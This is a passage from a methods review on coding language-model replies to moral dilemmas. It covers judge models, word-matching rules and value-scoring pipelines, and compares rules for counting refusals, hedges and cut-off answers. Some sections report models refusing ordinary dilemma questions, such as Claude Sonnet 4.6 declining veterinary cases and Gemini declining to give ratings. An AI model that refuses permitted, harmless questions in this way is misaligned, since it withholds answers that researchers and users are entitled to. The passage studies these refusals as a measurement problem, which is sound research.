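| Huang, coding the same reply twice | 88.0% of 25 | 0 |

Huang agreed with the Claude judge about as often as with Huang's own earlier codes. Any judge would struggle to do better on these replies, because the remaining uncertainty comes from their wording. Huang and a judge recorded opposite decisions on only one reply, which Huang coded as uncommitted on a second look.

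The audit has two limits. Its only human coder also designed the study, so the audit can't show whether other people would draw the line between a decision and a hedge in the same place. And because the sample consists mostly of hard cases, it can't be used to estimate the error rate across all replies or find mistakes that both judges make on easy ones. Checking a small random sample as well would address the second limit. If people check 200 randomly chosen replies and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1.5%, by the rule of thumb that the upper limit is about three divided by the sample size. The hard cases are still needed to find out where the codes are uncertain.

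### Matching rules and trained classifiers

Judge models cost money and, as the veterinary cases show, can refuse. *An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (Stroligo, Shamray and colleagues, 2026) compared two cheaper methods on 2,047 replies to a personality questionnaire and two sets of quiz questions. The first, a matching rule, picks the option with the largest share of its words in the reply, and records "none" if nothing matches or two options tie. The second is a small language model trained to judge whether a reply and an option mean the same thing. The researchers tried four versions of this model, which differed mainly in how they learned to recognise replies that fit no option.

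The matching rule beat all four. This seems to contradict Wang, Ma and colleagues, whose trained classifier did far better than string matching, but their classifier learned from real replies, while Stroligo and colleagues trained theirs mostly on artificial ones, made by inserting answer options into 67 hand-written templates and paraphrasing the results. The test also favored the matching rule, because most models repeated the option they chose. The researchers left out replies on which their human annotators disagreed, which removed some of the hardest cases.

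Word matching is much less suited to free responses to a dilemma. Suppose the options are "tell the other colleague" and "keep the secret". The reply "I would not keep the secret" contains every word of the second option but only "the" from the first, so the rule records KEEP even though the reply rejects that option. "I couldn't stay silent" matches neither option and is recorded as "none". Word matching is sensible when the prompt asks for one of the listed answers and the model adds a sentence around it. When the model describes an action in its own words, the coder has to understand negation and paraphrase, so a judge model or a classifier trained on real replies is safer.

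### Inferring values from what a reply says

Even perfect transcription shows only that a model would tell, but many researchers also want to know which values led to that choice. As part of a larger comparison of response formats, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, tested how much the values identified depend on the coder. They scored the same free answers with five automatic pipelines, each looking for psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, benevolence and power.

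| Pipeline | Answers given any value | Answers with several active values |
|---|---|---|
| Extract statements about values, then score support or opposition (ValueLlama) | 53.1% | 26.4% |
| Extract the same statements, then detect which values are present (DeBERTa) | 96.3% | 0.3% |
| Detect values in each sentence, then average (DeBERTa) | 97.1% | 1.1% |
| Detect values in the whole answer (DeBERTa) | 97.1% | 12.6% |
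| Score the whole answer on all ten values (FULCRA) | 97.1% | 95.7% |

The first pipeline detected no values in almost half the answers, while the last detected several in nearly every answer. The first two rows are the most informative comparison because both pipelines start from the same extracted statements. Changing only the final scorer moved universalism (concern for all people and for nature) from ninth among the ten values to first.

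Some of that reversal is expected, because ValueLlama measures whether an answer supports or opposes a value, while the DeBERTa classifier measures only whether the value is present. An answer that condemns someone's hunger for power mentions power but doesn't endorse it, so the two should disagree. The average also mixes how often a value comes up with how strongly the answers support it. ValueLlama found universalism in 4.5% of answers, with average support of .96 out of 1. It found self-direction, the value of choosing for oneself, in 28.5% of answers, with average support of .30. Self-direction still ranks higher because it comes up much more often.

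Other differences look like mistakes. Chetvergov and colleagues read eight answers that ValueLlama scored as zero and the classifier scored strongly, and all eight contained an explicit statement about a value. They chose these answers because the two scores disagreed, so the result doesn't give an error rate, but it means a zero from ValueLlama is poor evidence that an answer expresses no values.

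People also had trouble with the task. Three annotators read 200 answers and marked each of the ten values as absent, supported, opposed or mentioned without a clear direction. Pairs of annotators agreed on whether a value was present 73.8% of the time on average, with a kappa of .415. Kappa was .403 across all four labels. The researchers call this moderate agreement and used the majority view as a reference for three of the pipelines.

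FULCRA came closest to the majority's judgments. Given one value that the majority found in an answer and one that it didn't, FULCRA scored the first higher about 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the extraction-and-DeBERTa pipeline and 59% for ValueLlama. Chance would be 50%. The comparison is uneven, because FULCRA's scores covered only 91 of the 200 answers and ValueLlama is designed to measure direction. FULCRA is also nearly useless for naming an answer's main value, because its top two scores typically differed by less than a thousandth of a point.

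### Why decisions are easier to code than values

Some of the gap between the two tasks comes from the models that do the coding. Huang used large, recent judge models, while the STONIC pipelines rely mostly on smaller, specialised ones. But human coders show the same gap. The two people who coded agreement and disagreement in the political texts reached a kappa of .93. Röttger and colleagues had two people sort the unusable replies into those that argued both sides, argued one side, refused or did none of these, and their kappa was .66. Human coders judging the presence of values in the STONIC answers reached .415. Better coding models would therefore improve value inference only up to a point.

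The office dilemma suggests why. TELL and KEEP exclude each other, and a sentence in the reply usually shows which one applies. But a reply can express one value, several or none. "Nobody should lose money because I kept quiet" might be about care for the colleague, a duty to be honest, or guilt, and nothing in the reply shows which reading is correct. Coders also have to decide how strong a hint must be to count as expressing a value, and they set that threshold differently.

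Researchers can avoid part of the problem by labelling each course of action with values in advance, as Mahajan and colleagues did. A judge then only has to record the decision. People still have to make the difficult judgement, but they make it once per dilemma instead of once per reply, and readers can inspect it. However, every TELL counts equally for all the values on its label, even when the reply gives only one of them as the reason.

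Researchers can also ask the model which value mattered most. They then transcribe the value named in the reply instead of inferring one. This gives a reliable record of the model's explanation, but the explanation may not describe what produced the choice.

### Argument order and response length

Instead of looking at which values a reply mentions, Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, looked at which it mentions first. They asked small open-weight models from five families to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma, starting with the values the model preferred most. GPT-4o then separated the arguments and assigned values to each from a list of 301. For every reply that mentions a value, the researchers divided the position of the first such argument by the number of arguments. A value's preference score is the average of these fractions with a minus sign,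 so values that come up early score higher:

score = −average of (position of first mention / number of arguments).

If honesty first appears in the second of ten arguments in one reply and the fifth of ten in another, its score is −(0.2 + 0.5)/2 = −0.35. Replies that never mention honesty are left out of the average, so a value that appears once in a thousand replies, but in first place, would outrank one that appears in every reply and usually comes second. With 301 possible values, many will be mentioned only a few times, so their positions in the ranking will be mostly noise.

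Nair and Wang compared these scores with preferences from short answers, in which the models only chose an action. The two correlated weakly, though somewhat better in models trained to follow instructions or human preferences. The two sets of scores come from different calculations, so the weak correlation doesn't establish that length changes a model's values. For the short answers, they used TrueSkill, a rating system for team games. They treated each action as a team of values and updated the rating of every value in the team after a win or loss. Choosing TELL and putting honesty first in a list of arguments are also different tasks, so some disagreement would be likely even at equal length.

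The comparison among longer answers is cleaner because only the number of arguments changes. Rankings from ten and twenty arguments matched each other better than either matched rankings from five, and agreement was generally lower on public issues such as crime and automation than on everyday dilemmas. A model asked for five arguments has to leave out values it would reach later in a list of twenty, and the order may change when it plans a longer text.

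Argument order is even harder to interpret when nobody has asked the model to rank its arguments. People often begin with the point they are about to reject, and models have learned from their writing. A reply to the office dilemma might begin "I made a promise, and that matters", spend a paragraph on loyalty, and end by deciding to tell, so it discusses loyalty first even though its decision favours honesty.

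Length can also change a score when the model's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a pipeline scores each sentence for honesty and takes the average, as one of the STONIC pipelines did. A two-sentence reply with one sentence at 0.9 and one at 0 gets 0.45. If the model adds two sentences of practical advice that score 0, the average falls to 0.225. Scoring the text as a whole avoids this dilution, but gives longer replies more chances to mention another value. The position formula has a similar problem, since a value in first place gets −0.2 in a list of five and −0.05 in a list of twenty.

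Researchers who infer values should therefore fix the length of replies, or at least compare models only at similar lengths. Otherwise, two models with the same opinions could get different value profiles because one writes longer replies. Transcription is probably less sensitive to length, because one clear sentence is enough to identify the choice, though a long reply has more room to qualify it. Coding the first sentence and the full text separately would show how often a model states a choice and then takes it back.

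## Coding refusals and unclear answers

Some replies contain no decision for even a perfect judge to record. How a researcher counts these non-answers can change which of two models appears to favour an option more strongly. Suppose two models each face the office dilemma 100 times. Model P gives 45 TELLs, 15 KEEPs and 40 non-answers, and Model Q gives 58 TELLs, 32 KEEPs and 10 non-answers. If the researcher drops the non-answers, Model P appears to favour telling more strongly, by 75% to 64%. If the researcher counts every non-answer as a failure to tell, Model Q does, by 58% to 45%.

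### Seven kinds of non-answer

| Type | Example from the office dilemma | What a researcher can do |
|---|---|---|
| Policy refusal | I can't help with questions about confidential information. | Record a refusal and the subject that set it off |
| Declining to take sides | This is a personal decision, and it isn't my place to make it. | Record it separately from refusals |
| Balanced hedge | There is a good case for telling and a good case for staying silent. | Record it as undecided |
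| Conditional answer | I would tell if the loss were serious, and otherwise keep quiet. | State the missing fact and ask again |
| Third option | I would urge the first colleague to tell them. | Ask what the model would do if that failed |
| Format failure | Telling seems right to me. (The prompt asked for a letter.) | Read the choice from the text |
| Cut-off output | There are three things to weigh. The first is the promise, which | Raise the length limit and ask again |

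These types differ in whether there is a choice to recover. A format failure usually contains a choice, and a cut-off reply would probably have given one. Hedges, conditional answers and third options pick neither TELL nor KEEP, but they are still answers. Refusals are harder to interpret, because the model might have had a clear preference that it didn't state, or no preference at all.

Some services run a separate filter that blocks certain replies, so a refusal may not come from the model. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, tested a Google model with its safety filters off and with them set to block only the content most likely to be unsafe. A blocked reply reflects the filter and doesn't show which option the model would have picked.

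Responses cut off by a length limit may not be a random subset. A model that reasons before it answers may write more when the options are close, so a tight limit would remove mostly close calls. The remaining answers would make the model's preferences look stronger than they are.

Researchers often detect refusals by searching for stock phrases, which can miss some refusals and wrongly count other answers as refusals. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, searched for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able". Their original search missed 20 refusals because the model's replies had a curly apostrophe in "can't" and the search phrase had a straight one. All 20 were replies to prompts about North Koreans. With the error, the model seemed to refuse those prompts 15% more often than prompts about Americans, when the true figure was 76%.

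With dilemmas, it is also easy to make the opposite error and count an answer as a refusal. "I cannot keep this secret while a colleague loses money" is a firm TELL, but a phrase search would code it as a refusal. Huang found a related problem with rating questions. Of the 121 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replies that the detection rule flagged as refusals, 118 discussed the dilemma and only declined to put a number on a moral question. This didn't change Huang's results, since neither kind of reply has a usable rating. But a study of refusal rates using the same rule would have overstated this model's rate about fortyfold.

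### Recording commitment before direction

A coder should first decide whether a reply commits to a course of action, and only then record which one. In practice this takes four fields:

1. Does the reply commit to TELL or KEEP? (yes or no)
2. If yes, which one?
3. If no, which type of non-answer is it?
4. Does it include a disclaimer or warning?

With a single list of codes, such as TELL, KEEP and "other", a coder may guess a direction from the tone of a hedged reply that has four sentences on honesty and two on loyalty. Separate fields also show where the coding is unreliable. Huang's two judge models disagreed only about whether a reply committed to anything, so nearly all the doubt would be in the first field.

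The fourth field is for replies such as "As an AI I have no colleagues, but I would tell them." Khorramrouz and Levy put replies that comply with a request but add a warning in a separate category called partial refusal. For a dilemma, this reply should still count as a committed TELL despite the disclaimer. The disclaimer is worth recording because disclaimers and refusals can follow different patterns. In one of the datasets that Kashif and colleagues studied, the one model that refused did so much more often for North Koreans than for Americans. Yet among the replies that survived the refusal filter, 28 of the 160 about Americans opened by mentioning that the writer was an AI, compared with 8 of the 137 about North Koreans.

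Researchers should also keep the original text. With the text and the four fields, anyone can apply a different counting rule later. Readers can't recover counts of 45 TELLs, 15 KEEPs and 40 non-answers from a published choice rate of 75% alone.

### Six rules for the same replies

| Rule | What it assumes about the non-answers | TELL, Model P | TELL, Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | They would split like the committed answers | 75% | 64% |
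| Count each as half | They would split evenly | 65% | 63% |
| Count them as not TELL | None would be TELL | 45% | 58% |
| Assign the most common answer | All would be TELL, since TELL is more common | 85% | 68% |
| Ask again until the reply is valid | The later replies show what the earlier ones would have been | 75% if every asking is alike | 64% if every asking is alike |
| Keep them as a category | Nothing | 45% TELL, 15% KEEP, 40% neither | 58% TELL, 32% KEEP, 10% neither |

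Each rule that produces a single percentage fills in the missing choices, whether or not the researcher thinks of it that way. Let q be the share of the non-answers that would have been TELL if the model had chosen. Then

TELL share = (TELLs + q × non-answers) / all askings.

This gives 45 + 40q percent for Model P and 58 + 10q percent for Model Q. Halving sets q to 0.5, and dropping sets it to 0.75 for Model P and 0.64 for Model Q. If q is the same for both models, Model P is ahead when q is above 13/30, or about 0.43. Which model is ahead therefore depends on q, which nobody has observed.

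Halving non-answers equally between the two options pulls every model's score towards 50%, most strongly for the models that answer least. A model that always refuses gets the same score as one that is exactly indifferent. Scherrer and colleagues halved non-answers only when a question form produced no valid reply, and otherwise dropped them. With ten samples per form, one TELL and nine refusals count as 100% TELL, while ten refusals count as 50%, so a single reply can move the result for that form by 50 percentage points.

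Assigning the most common answer to refusals and unclear responses exaggerates the majority whenever the committed answers are split. It makes more sense when a model nearly always gives the same answer. If 29 of 30 trials produce TELL and the other is blank, TELL is a good guess for the blank.

### Asking again until the model answers

Asking again leaves almost no gaps in the data. If Model P gives a non-answer 40% of the time and each attempt is independent, it needs 1.67 attempts on average to produce a choice, and only about one question in 10,000 would remain unanswered after ten. Asking again gives the same result as dropping non-answers, because the researcher still uses only the valid replies. At temperature 0 it rarely works, because the model will usually repeat the same refusal.

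Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, applied this rule to 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, allowing up to ten attempts per reply. Most models needed fewer than two attempts on average, though some needed many more. Small changes to the prompt had a fairly large effect on how often models responded, and many apparent refusals were replies in the wrong format.

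Very different patterns can produce the same average, however. A model that fails 47% of the time on every dilemma needs 1.9 attempts on average. So does a model that answers 90% of the dilemmas on the first attempt and fails all ten attempts on the rest. Asking again would complete the first model's data but would not fill the gaps in the second's. Samway and colleagues published the share of valid replies after each attempt, so readers can see how much repeated asking was needed.

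A valid reply may also fail to reflect a preference. In one of Samway and colleagues' examples, a model had to choose between saving two criminals and saving two women. It wrote that there was no justifiable reason to favour either group and picked "the first group as presented". In another, a model choosing between a man and a woman wrote that the decision had to be random, then chose the man. Both replies satisfy the format and count as choices. If a model declines at first and gives a reply like this when asked again, the retry replaces an informative non-answer with an arbitrary choice.

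It is therefore safer to ask again only after format failures and cut-offs, and to leave refusals and hedges as they are.

### When dropping is harmless

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing, following Donald Rubin's 1976 work. The reason determines whether dropping non-answers is safe, causes a bias that can be corrected, or gives misleading results.

Data are missing completely at random when the gaps are unrelated to the answers. Suppose a server fails during 40 of the 100 times Model P is asked a question. The failures would remove TELL and KEEP answers in proportion to their frequency, leaving a smaller sample of 60. Dropping the failed attempts reduces precision somewhat but doesn't bias the result.

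Data are called "missing at random", a confusing name, when the gaps depend only on something the researcher has recorded. Suppose that in half of Model P's trials the secret in the office dilemma was about the firm's plans, and in the other half it was about the first colleague's health.

| Version | TELL | KEEP | Non-answers | TELL among committed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's plans | 40 | 10 | 0 | 80% |
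| The colleague's health | 5 | 5 | 40 | 50% |
| Both | 45 | 15 | 40 | 75% |

The pooled figure of 75% mostly reflects the version about the firm's plans, which supplied 50 of the 60 answers. If the model's refusals in the health version were unrelated to what it would have chosen there, the researcher can correct for this imbalance by averaging the two versions' rates, which gives 65%. Asking again until each version has 50 valid answers would give about the same figure, so in this case it also improves on simply dropping the non-answers.

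Data are missing not at random when whether an answer is missing depends on the answer itself, even after the researcher accounts for all the recorded data. For example, the model might decline mainly when it leans towards KEEP, because it has learned that admitting to silence looks bad. Most of the missing answers would then be KEEPs, but the 60 committed answers would not show this.

A short formula covers all three cases. Let m be the share of non-answers and r the share of TELL among the committed answers. The TELL share with every gap filled in would be (1 − m)r + mq, and dropping reports r, so

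error from dropping = r − [(1 − m)r + mq] = m(r − q).

Dropping non-answers causes little error when they are rare or would have split much like the committed answers. For Model P the error is 0.4 × (0.75 − q), where q is the share of non-answers that would have been TELL. Dropping them could therefore overstate the TELL share by up to 30 percentage points or understate it by up to 10. For Model Q the limits are about 6 and 4 points.

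### Worst-case bounds

A researcher who doesn't want to guess q can report the whole range it allows. If none of the non-answers would have been TELL, Model P's share is 45%. If all of them would have been, it is 85%. In general,

TELLs / all askings ≤ TELL share ≤ (TELLs + non-answers) / all askings.

For Model Q the range is 58% to 68%. The width of the range always equals the non-answer rate, which is 40 percentage points for Model P and 10 for Model Q. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach to missing data, which is appealing because it needs no assumption about why the data are missing.

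Model Q's range lies inside Model P's, so these replies can't show which model favours telling more. They show that Model Q would pick TELL most of the time, whereas Model P would do so only if at least 6 of its 40 non-answers would have been TELL.

Asking the question more times reduces sampling error but doesn't narrow the bounds themselves. With a hundred askings, sampling error would stretch Model P's range to roughly 35% to 92%. Ten thousand askings would remove nearly all of that error but still leave a gap of about 40 points. Better coding is more useful because it can narrow this gap. If 8 of the 40 non-answers are format failures, of which 6 clearly mean TELL and 2 mean KEEP, the counts become 51 TELL, 17 KEEP and 32 non-answers, and the range shrinks to between 51% and 83%.

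The bounds assume that the model would have made a choice every time it gave a non-answer. This is reasonable for a reply that ran out of space, but it may be false for a balanced hedge, because the model may favour neither option. Researchers would do better to report hedges and conditional answers as results, and calculate the bounds only for refusals and lost replies. If Model P's 40 non-answers were 25 hedges and 15 refusals, the researcher could report that the model was openly undecided in 25% of the askings and would have picked TELL in 45% to 60%.

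### "Would not vote" in valuation surveys

There is a precedent in survey research for counting non-answers against an option. In 1993 a panel advising the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration recommended adding "would not vote" to "for" and "against" in surveys that ask how people would vote on an environmental programme funded by, for instance, higher taxes. Carson, Hanemann and colleagues (1998) tested the effect of this extra answer in *Referendum Design and Contingent Valuation*. When they recoded "would not vote" as a vote against, the split between for and against matched the split among people who weren't offered the extra answer. The estimates of what people would pay also stayed the same.

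The rule was justified there because a comparison group showed that the people who chose "would not vote" would otherwise have voted mostly against, so q was near zero. A researcher can run the same test on a model by asking the office dilemma with and without allowing it to decline. If Model P picks TELL in 45% of askings when it has to choose, the 40 non-answers replaced KEEPs. If it picks TELL in 85%, they replaced TELLs, and 65% would imply an even split.

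Forcing a choice may change how the model chooses, so the test can't prove which preference a particular non-answer concealed. The test also needs repeating for each kind of dilemma. Abstaining and voting against in a referendum are naturally associated because neither helps the programme pass, but the same relationship need not hold for TELL and KEEP.

### When few answers are missing

The choice of rule matters little when nearly every reply is usable. *GYROval*, which ranks 20 models on two scales of cultural values, excluded refusals and unreadable replies, which made up 2,658 of 148,500 English replies (1.79%). Only 51 of these were explicit refusals, and most of the rest were blank or unreadable.

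To check the exclusion rule, the researchers filled the gaps with each scenario's most common answer. They measured stability with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). Filling the gaps changed W by at most 0.0051. They also combined this choice with others, such as how to average the answers and whether to keep scenarios with fewer than five valid replies. All 48 combinations led to the same conclusions about how stable the ranking of models was across roles and topics.

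This check was unlikely to find a problem, though. At temperature 0 the models almost always repeated themselves, with a median consistency of about 99.5%. If all the valid replies to a scenario are the same, filling its gaps with that answer doesn't change its score. Of the 2,658 missing replies, 1,140 could not be filled. They came from 38 cases in which a model gave no valid reply to a scenario in 30 attempts, so there was no most common answer to use.

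Worst-case bounds would be a harder test. Alice AI LLM, YandexGPT and YandexGPT-Lite each had no usable replies for 11 scenarios, about 5% of the set. Assigning all 11 to one side or the other could move each model's overall score across a range of about five points. Models in the middle of the ranking were often closer together than that, while those at the ends were further apart. The overall ranking would probably hold, but the exact places of these three models are less certain.

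### When refusals cluster

A low average refusal rate can also hide refusals concentrated on a few items. In Huang's experiment, 4.3% of trials were flagged as refusals, and the great majority came from the two veterinary dilemmas. Leaving these out of the main results kept the comparison between models fair, but the results don't cover how the models handle the kind of case they refused.

Refusals also depended on settings with no obvious connection to values. With reasoning off or set to low effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused between 471 and 479 of 480 rating questions about the veterinary dilemmas. Huang also collected answers with an 8,000-token reasoning budget in the same period, and the model refused none of the questions. It typically used almost none of that budget, so long deliberation probably doesn't explain the difference. Sonnet 4.6 also began refusing these dilemmas between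 two rounds of data collection, although the model name stayed the same.

Format failures can depend on the software used to send the questions. Huang compared questions sent directly to the models with questions sent through developers' command-line tools, which add their own instructions to the prompt. The share of readable answers differed between the two routes by 41 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning and by 0.2 points for GPT-5.5. The two sets of answers were also collected on different dates, so the tools may not have caused the whole difference.

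Refusals are more worrying when they depend on who the question is about. Kashif and colleagues gave three small models two datasets of prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health histories. In one dataset, they asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person, and in the other, they asked what should be done in cases such as an application for housing assistance. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused, but Llama 3.1 refused often and unevenly.

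| Prompts | Refusals, North Korean | Refusals, American |
|---|---|---|
| How the model would feel | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 |
| What should be done | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 |

Dropping the refusals from the second dataset leaves only two replies for estimating how Llama treats North Koreans. Worst-case bounds for any choice rate based on those replies would span 97 percentage points.

Scoring the refusals as ordinary text did not help. Kashif and colleagues ran them through seven tools that rate text for bias. In the first dataset, when refusals were left out, one word-list tool rated the replies about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as those about Americans. Including the refusals lowered the ratio to 1.95, because a polite refusal contains few biased words. The model refused more often when asked about North Koreans, so including the refusals made its treatment of them look better.

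Khorramrouz and Levy found uneven refusals in larger models and across many more groups. They asked GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B to write demeaning material about 41 groups, using the same 800 templates for each. Among religious groups, the models refused requests about Jews and Muslims most often and requests about Taoists least often. Most of the models refused requests about transgender people more often than requests about men or women, but GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender. Refusing is the right response to all these requests, so the results show how evenly the models' safeguards work, not which groups the models favour. They also show that changing only the group in a prompt can change whether a model answers.

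The same thing could distort a preference profile built from dilemmas. Suppose a researcher varies the nationality of the colleague who stands to lose money. For one nationality, the model gives 45 TELLs, 15 KEEPs and 40 refusals. For another, it gives 72 TELLs, 24 KEEPs and 4 refusals. The model favours warning the first colleague much less often, but TELLs make up 75% of committed answers in both cases, so the two colleagues appear to be treated equally.

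### When a refusal is itself a preference

*GYROval* argues against treating refusals as a sign of a model's values, because refusals partly reflect regulations and safety policies that differ between countries. This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't settle the matter on its own, because training also shapes whether a model picks TELL or KEEP, and researchers still count those answers as its preferences.

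A more useful test is whether the refusals behave like a preference, which should persist across changes in wording and settings but respond to the stakes. The veterinary refusals fail this test in Sonnet 4.6, since they went from nearly universal to absent when the reasoning setting changed. A researcher could also test the effect of stakes by adding to the prompt that the other colleague will certainly lose the money if the model doesn't decide. A model that still declines is at least accepting that loss, whereas one that now picks TELL had only a weak reason to decline. Listing "decline to answer" as an option, like the neutral answers discussed earlier, would show whether the model chooses it over both TELL and KEEP.

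A refusal may sometimes express a definite view. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) found that models readily chose between saving people and animals, or more lives and fewer, but avoided choosing by gender. The models may have been avoiding a sensitive subject, or they may have been treating gender as irrelevant to whose life to save, which is a moral position many people hold. In the second case, counting each non-answer as half would represent the view fairly well, since a model that gives gender no weight should favour neither side. The paper also found that when models refused less, their choices came closer to people's, which suggests that refusals can make a profile unrepresentative.

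For predicting what would happen with a model in charge, a refusal matters for its effect, whatever the reason for it. A model running someone's email that declines to decide sends no warning, so Model P's 40 non-answers all have the same effect as KEEP, and 45% is the right figure for this purpose. But in the version of the dilemma where an email revealing the secret goes out tonight unless the model cancels it, doing nothing has the same effect as TELL, and the same counts would mean that the secret comes out in 85% of cases. Researchers can therefore reasonably count non-answers against an option only when they can say what happens if nobody acts.

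### Reporting commitment and direction separately

Reporting two numbers avoids most of these problems. The commitment rate is the share of trials in which the model picks a side, and the direction is the share of those trials in which it picks TELL.

| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment rate | 60% | 90% |
| TELL among commitments | 75% | 64% |
| TELL among all askings | 45% | 58% |
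| Worst-case bounds for TELL | 45–85% | 58–68% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the third, so separating them loses no information. The separate rows also show that Model P chooses TELL in a larger share of its answers, but answers much less often. Kashif and colleagues recommend a similar split for studies of bias, with each group's refusal rate reported next to the results for completed replies.

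Researchers should break both numbers down by dilemma, because a model with a 90% commitment rate may decline 10% of the time on every dilemma or every time on 10% of them. It also helps to set a minimum number of commitments per dilemma before looking at the results. Mahajan and colleagues' 99% cut-off was too loose to prevent comparisons based on very few answers.

Comparing models only on dilemmas that they all answer is fair, but the shared set can shrink quickly. If each of 20 models refuses a different random 5% of the dilemmas, only about 36% remain. In practice, models often refuse dilemmas on the same subjects, so more would remain, but the missing ones would be concentrated in those subjects.

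For a ranking of values, a researcher can adapt the bounds by fitting the scale several times. The first fit uses only the committed answers. Then, for each value of interest, the researcher fits the scale twice more, counting all non-answers in that value's comparisons first as wins and then as losses. If honesty ranks above loyalty in every fit, the non-answers can't explain its lead. If their order changes between fits, the ranking should show them as unresolved.

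## Whether the formats agree on the same dilemmas

Researchers can put the same dilemmas to a model in two formats and compare the coded answers. The answers may match in some ways but not in others.

### What agreement can mean

Suppose a model faces three dilemmas in which one option serves honesty and the other loyalty. The table shows how often it chooses the honest option.

| Dilemma | Forced choice | Free response |
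|---|---|---|
| The office secret | 70% | 45% |
| A reference for a weak job applicant | 60% | 35% |
| A friend's disappointing novel | 40% | 15% |

The dilemmas rank in the same order in both formats, and the correlation between the columns is 1. Yet the model usually favours honesty in two of the dilemmas when it has to pick a letter, and in none of them when it answers in its own words. A shift that affects all the dilemmas equally doesn't change the correlation, so a high correlation doesn't show that the formats produce the same choices.

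The opposite can also happen. If honesty's rates on three dilemmas were 90%, 75% and 60% in one format and 60%, 75% and 90% in the other, honesty would win all three in both formats, but the dilemmas would rank in reverse order.

Two formats can also produce the same choice but suggest different values. A model may choose TELL in both formats while its free responses mostly discuss the colleague's loss, so a scorer that reads the text would rank care above honesty. Comparisons between models may hold despite these differences. If a second model took the honest option ten points less often in every cell of the table, the first model would still rank as more honest in both formats.

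### Four ways of asking about 5,144 situations

Chetvergov and colleagues mainly compared formats in *STONIC*, which also included the scoring pipelines described earlier. They gave 5,144 situations from four published collections to 35 configurations of open-weight models. Twenty were chat models and 15 were base models, which are trained to continue text but not to follow instructions.

| Format | What the model had to do |
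|---|---|
| Rating | Read one supplied response at a time and say how closely it matched its own thoughts, using one of six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me" |
| Choice | Pick between two supplied responses, shown in both orders |
| Free answer | Say in its own words what should be done and why, without seeing the supplied responses |
| Own answer | Pick between its earlier free answer and each supplied response, in both orders |

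Three of the collections have two responses per situation, and the smallest, with 104 situations, has five. The models also filled in a 40-item values questionnaire unrelated to the situations. The researchers used temperature 0 and took one sample per prompt.

To test whether ratings predict choices, the researchers scored each pair of responses 1 if the model chose the one it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the one it had rated lower, and 0.5 if the ratings were equal. Chance would produce an average of 0.5. Only 17 configurations gave enough readable ratings and choices for the calculation, and all 17 scored above chance in every collection. Ten also met stricter requirements that the researchers had set in advance, including at least 80% readable answers in every collection and a result that held up when any one collection was left out. Scores among these ten ranged from 0.67 to 0.86,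 with a median of 0.73.

A score of 0.73 could mean that the model went against its own ratings in 27% of pairs, or that it never did and 54% of the pairs had equal ratings. Ties are probably common, because the model has only six phrases to choose from and both responses are defensible. The result is good evidence that ratings predict choices, but it doesn't show how often the two conflict.

The formats can disagree widely, as they did in one situation about a divorce. GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. In the forced-choice format, a different response won all eight of its comparisons. In its free answer, the model recommended consulting a divorce lawyer, making a plan and gathering resources.

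The models agreed with themselves most strongly when they compared their own answers with the supplied ones. Each comparison scored +1 if the model chose its own answer in both orders, −1 if it chose the supplied answer in both, and 0 if its choice changed with the order. All 17 configurations that met the requirements preferred their own answers, with average scores from 0.51 to 0.93 and a median of 0.79. A model would average 0.79 if it chose its own answer in both orders 85% of the time, chose the supplied answer in both 6% of the time, and switched 9% of the time.

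This is weaker evidence of a stable preference than it looks. The free answers include reasons, because the prompt asked for them, while many supplied responses only describe an action. Models also tend to favour text written by language models, as earlier sections described, so a model might prefer its own answer to a supplied response that recommends the same thing. Pairing each answer with one from another model that reached the opposite conclusion would be more informative.

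### How the value profiles compare

Chetvergov and colleagues also used each format to rank Schwartz's ten basic values. The table shows the average rank of five of them.

| Value | Questionnaire | Ratings | Choices | Free answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

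The columns average over different numbers of configurations, from 14 for the questionnaire to 34 for the free answers, so some of the differences may come from the mix of models. Comparing formats within each model avoids this problem. The median rank correlation was 0.73 between ratings and choices, 0.43 between ratings and free answers, and 0.50 between choices and free answers. It was 0.04 between the questionnaire and the free answers, so a model's questionnaire answers barely predicted the values in its writing.

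With only ten values, a single model's correlation must be at least about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. But the link between choices and free answers is unlikely to be due to chance, because it was positive in all 23 configurations where the researchers could calculate it.

The higher figure for ratings and choices partly reflects how the researchers built the profiles. Let v_A and v_B be the value scores of two supplied responses, and r_A and r_B the model's ratings of them. The situation then adds

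rating profile: ½(r_A − r_B)(v_A − v_B)

choice profile: +(v_A − v_B) if the model chooses A, or −(v_A − v_B) if it chooses B.

When there are two responses, the forced-choice and confidence-rated profiles are both multiples of the difference between the responses' value scores. They therefore point in exactly the same direction, unless the model chooses the response it rated lower, in which case they point in exactly opposite directions. A free response is a new text with its own value scores, so it can produce a different profile even if it recommends the same action.

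Missing data limits all of these comparisons. The scorer found no values in almost half of the free answers, and none of the 35 configurations reached the required 80% coverage of values in all four collections. Chetvergov and colleagues therefore report the correlations as estimates and draw no conclusion about whether the formats measure one shared profile.

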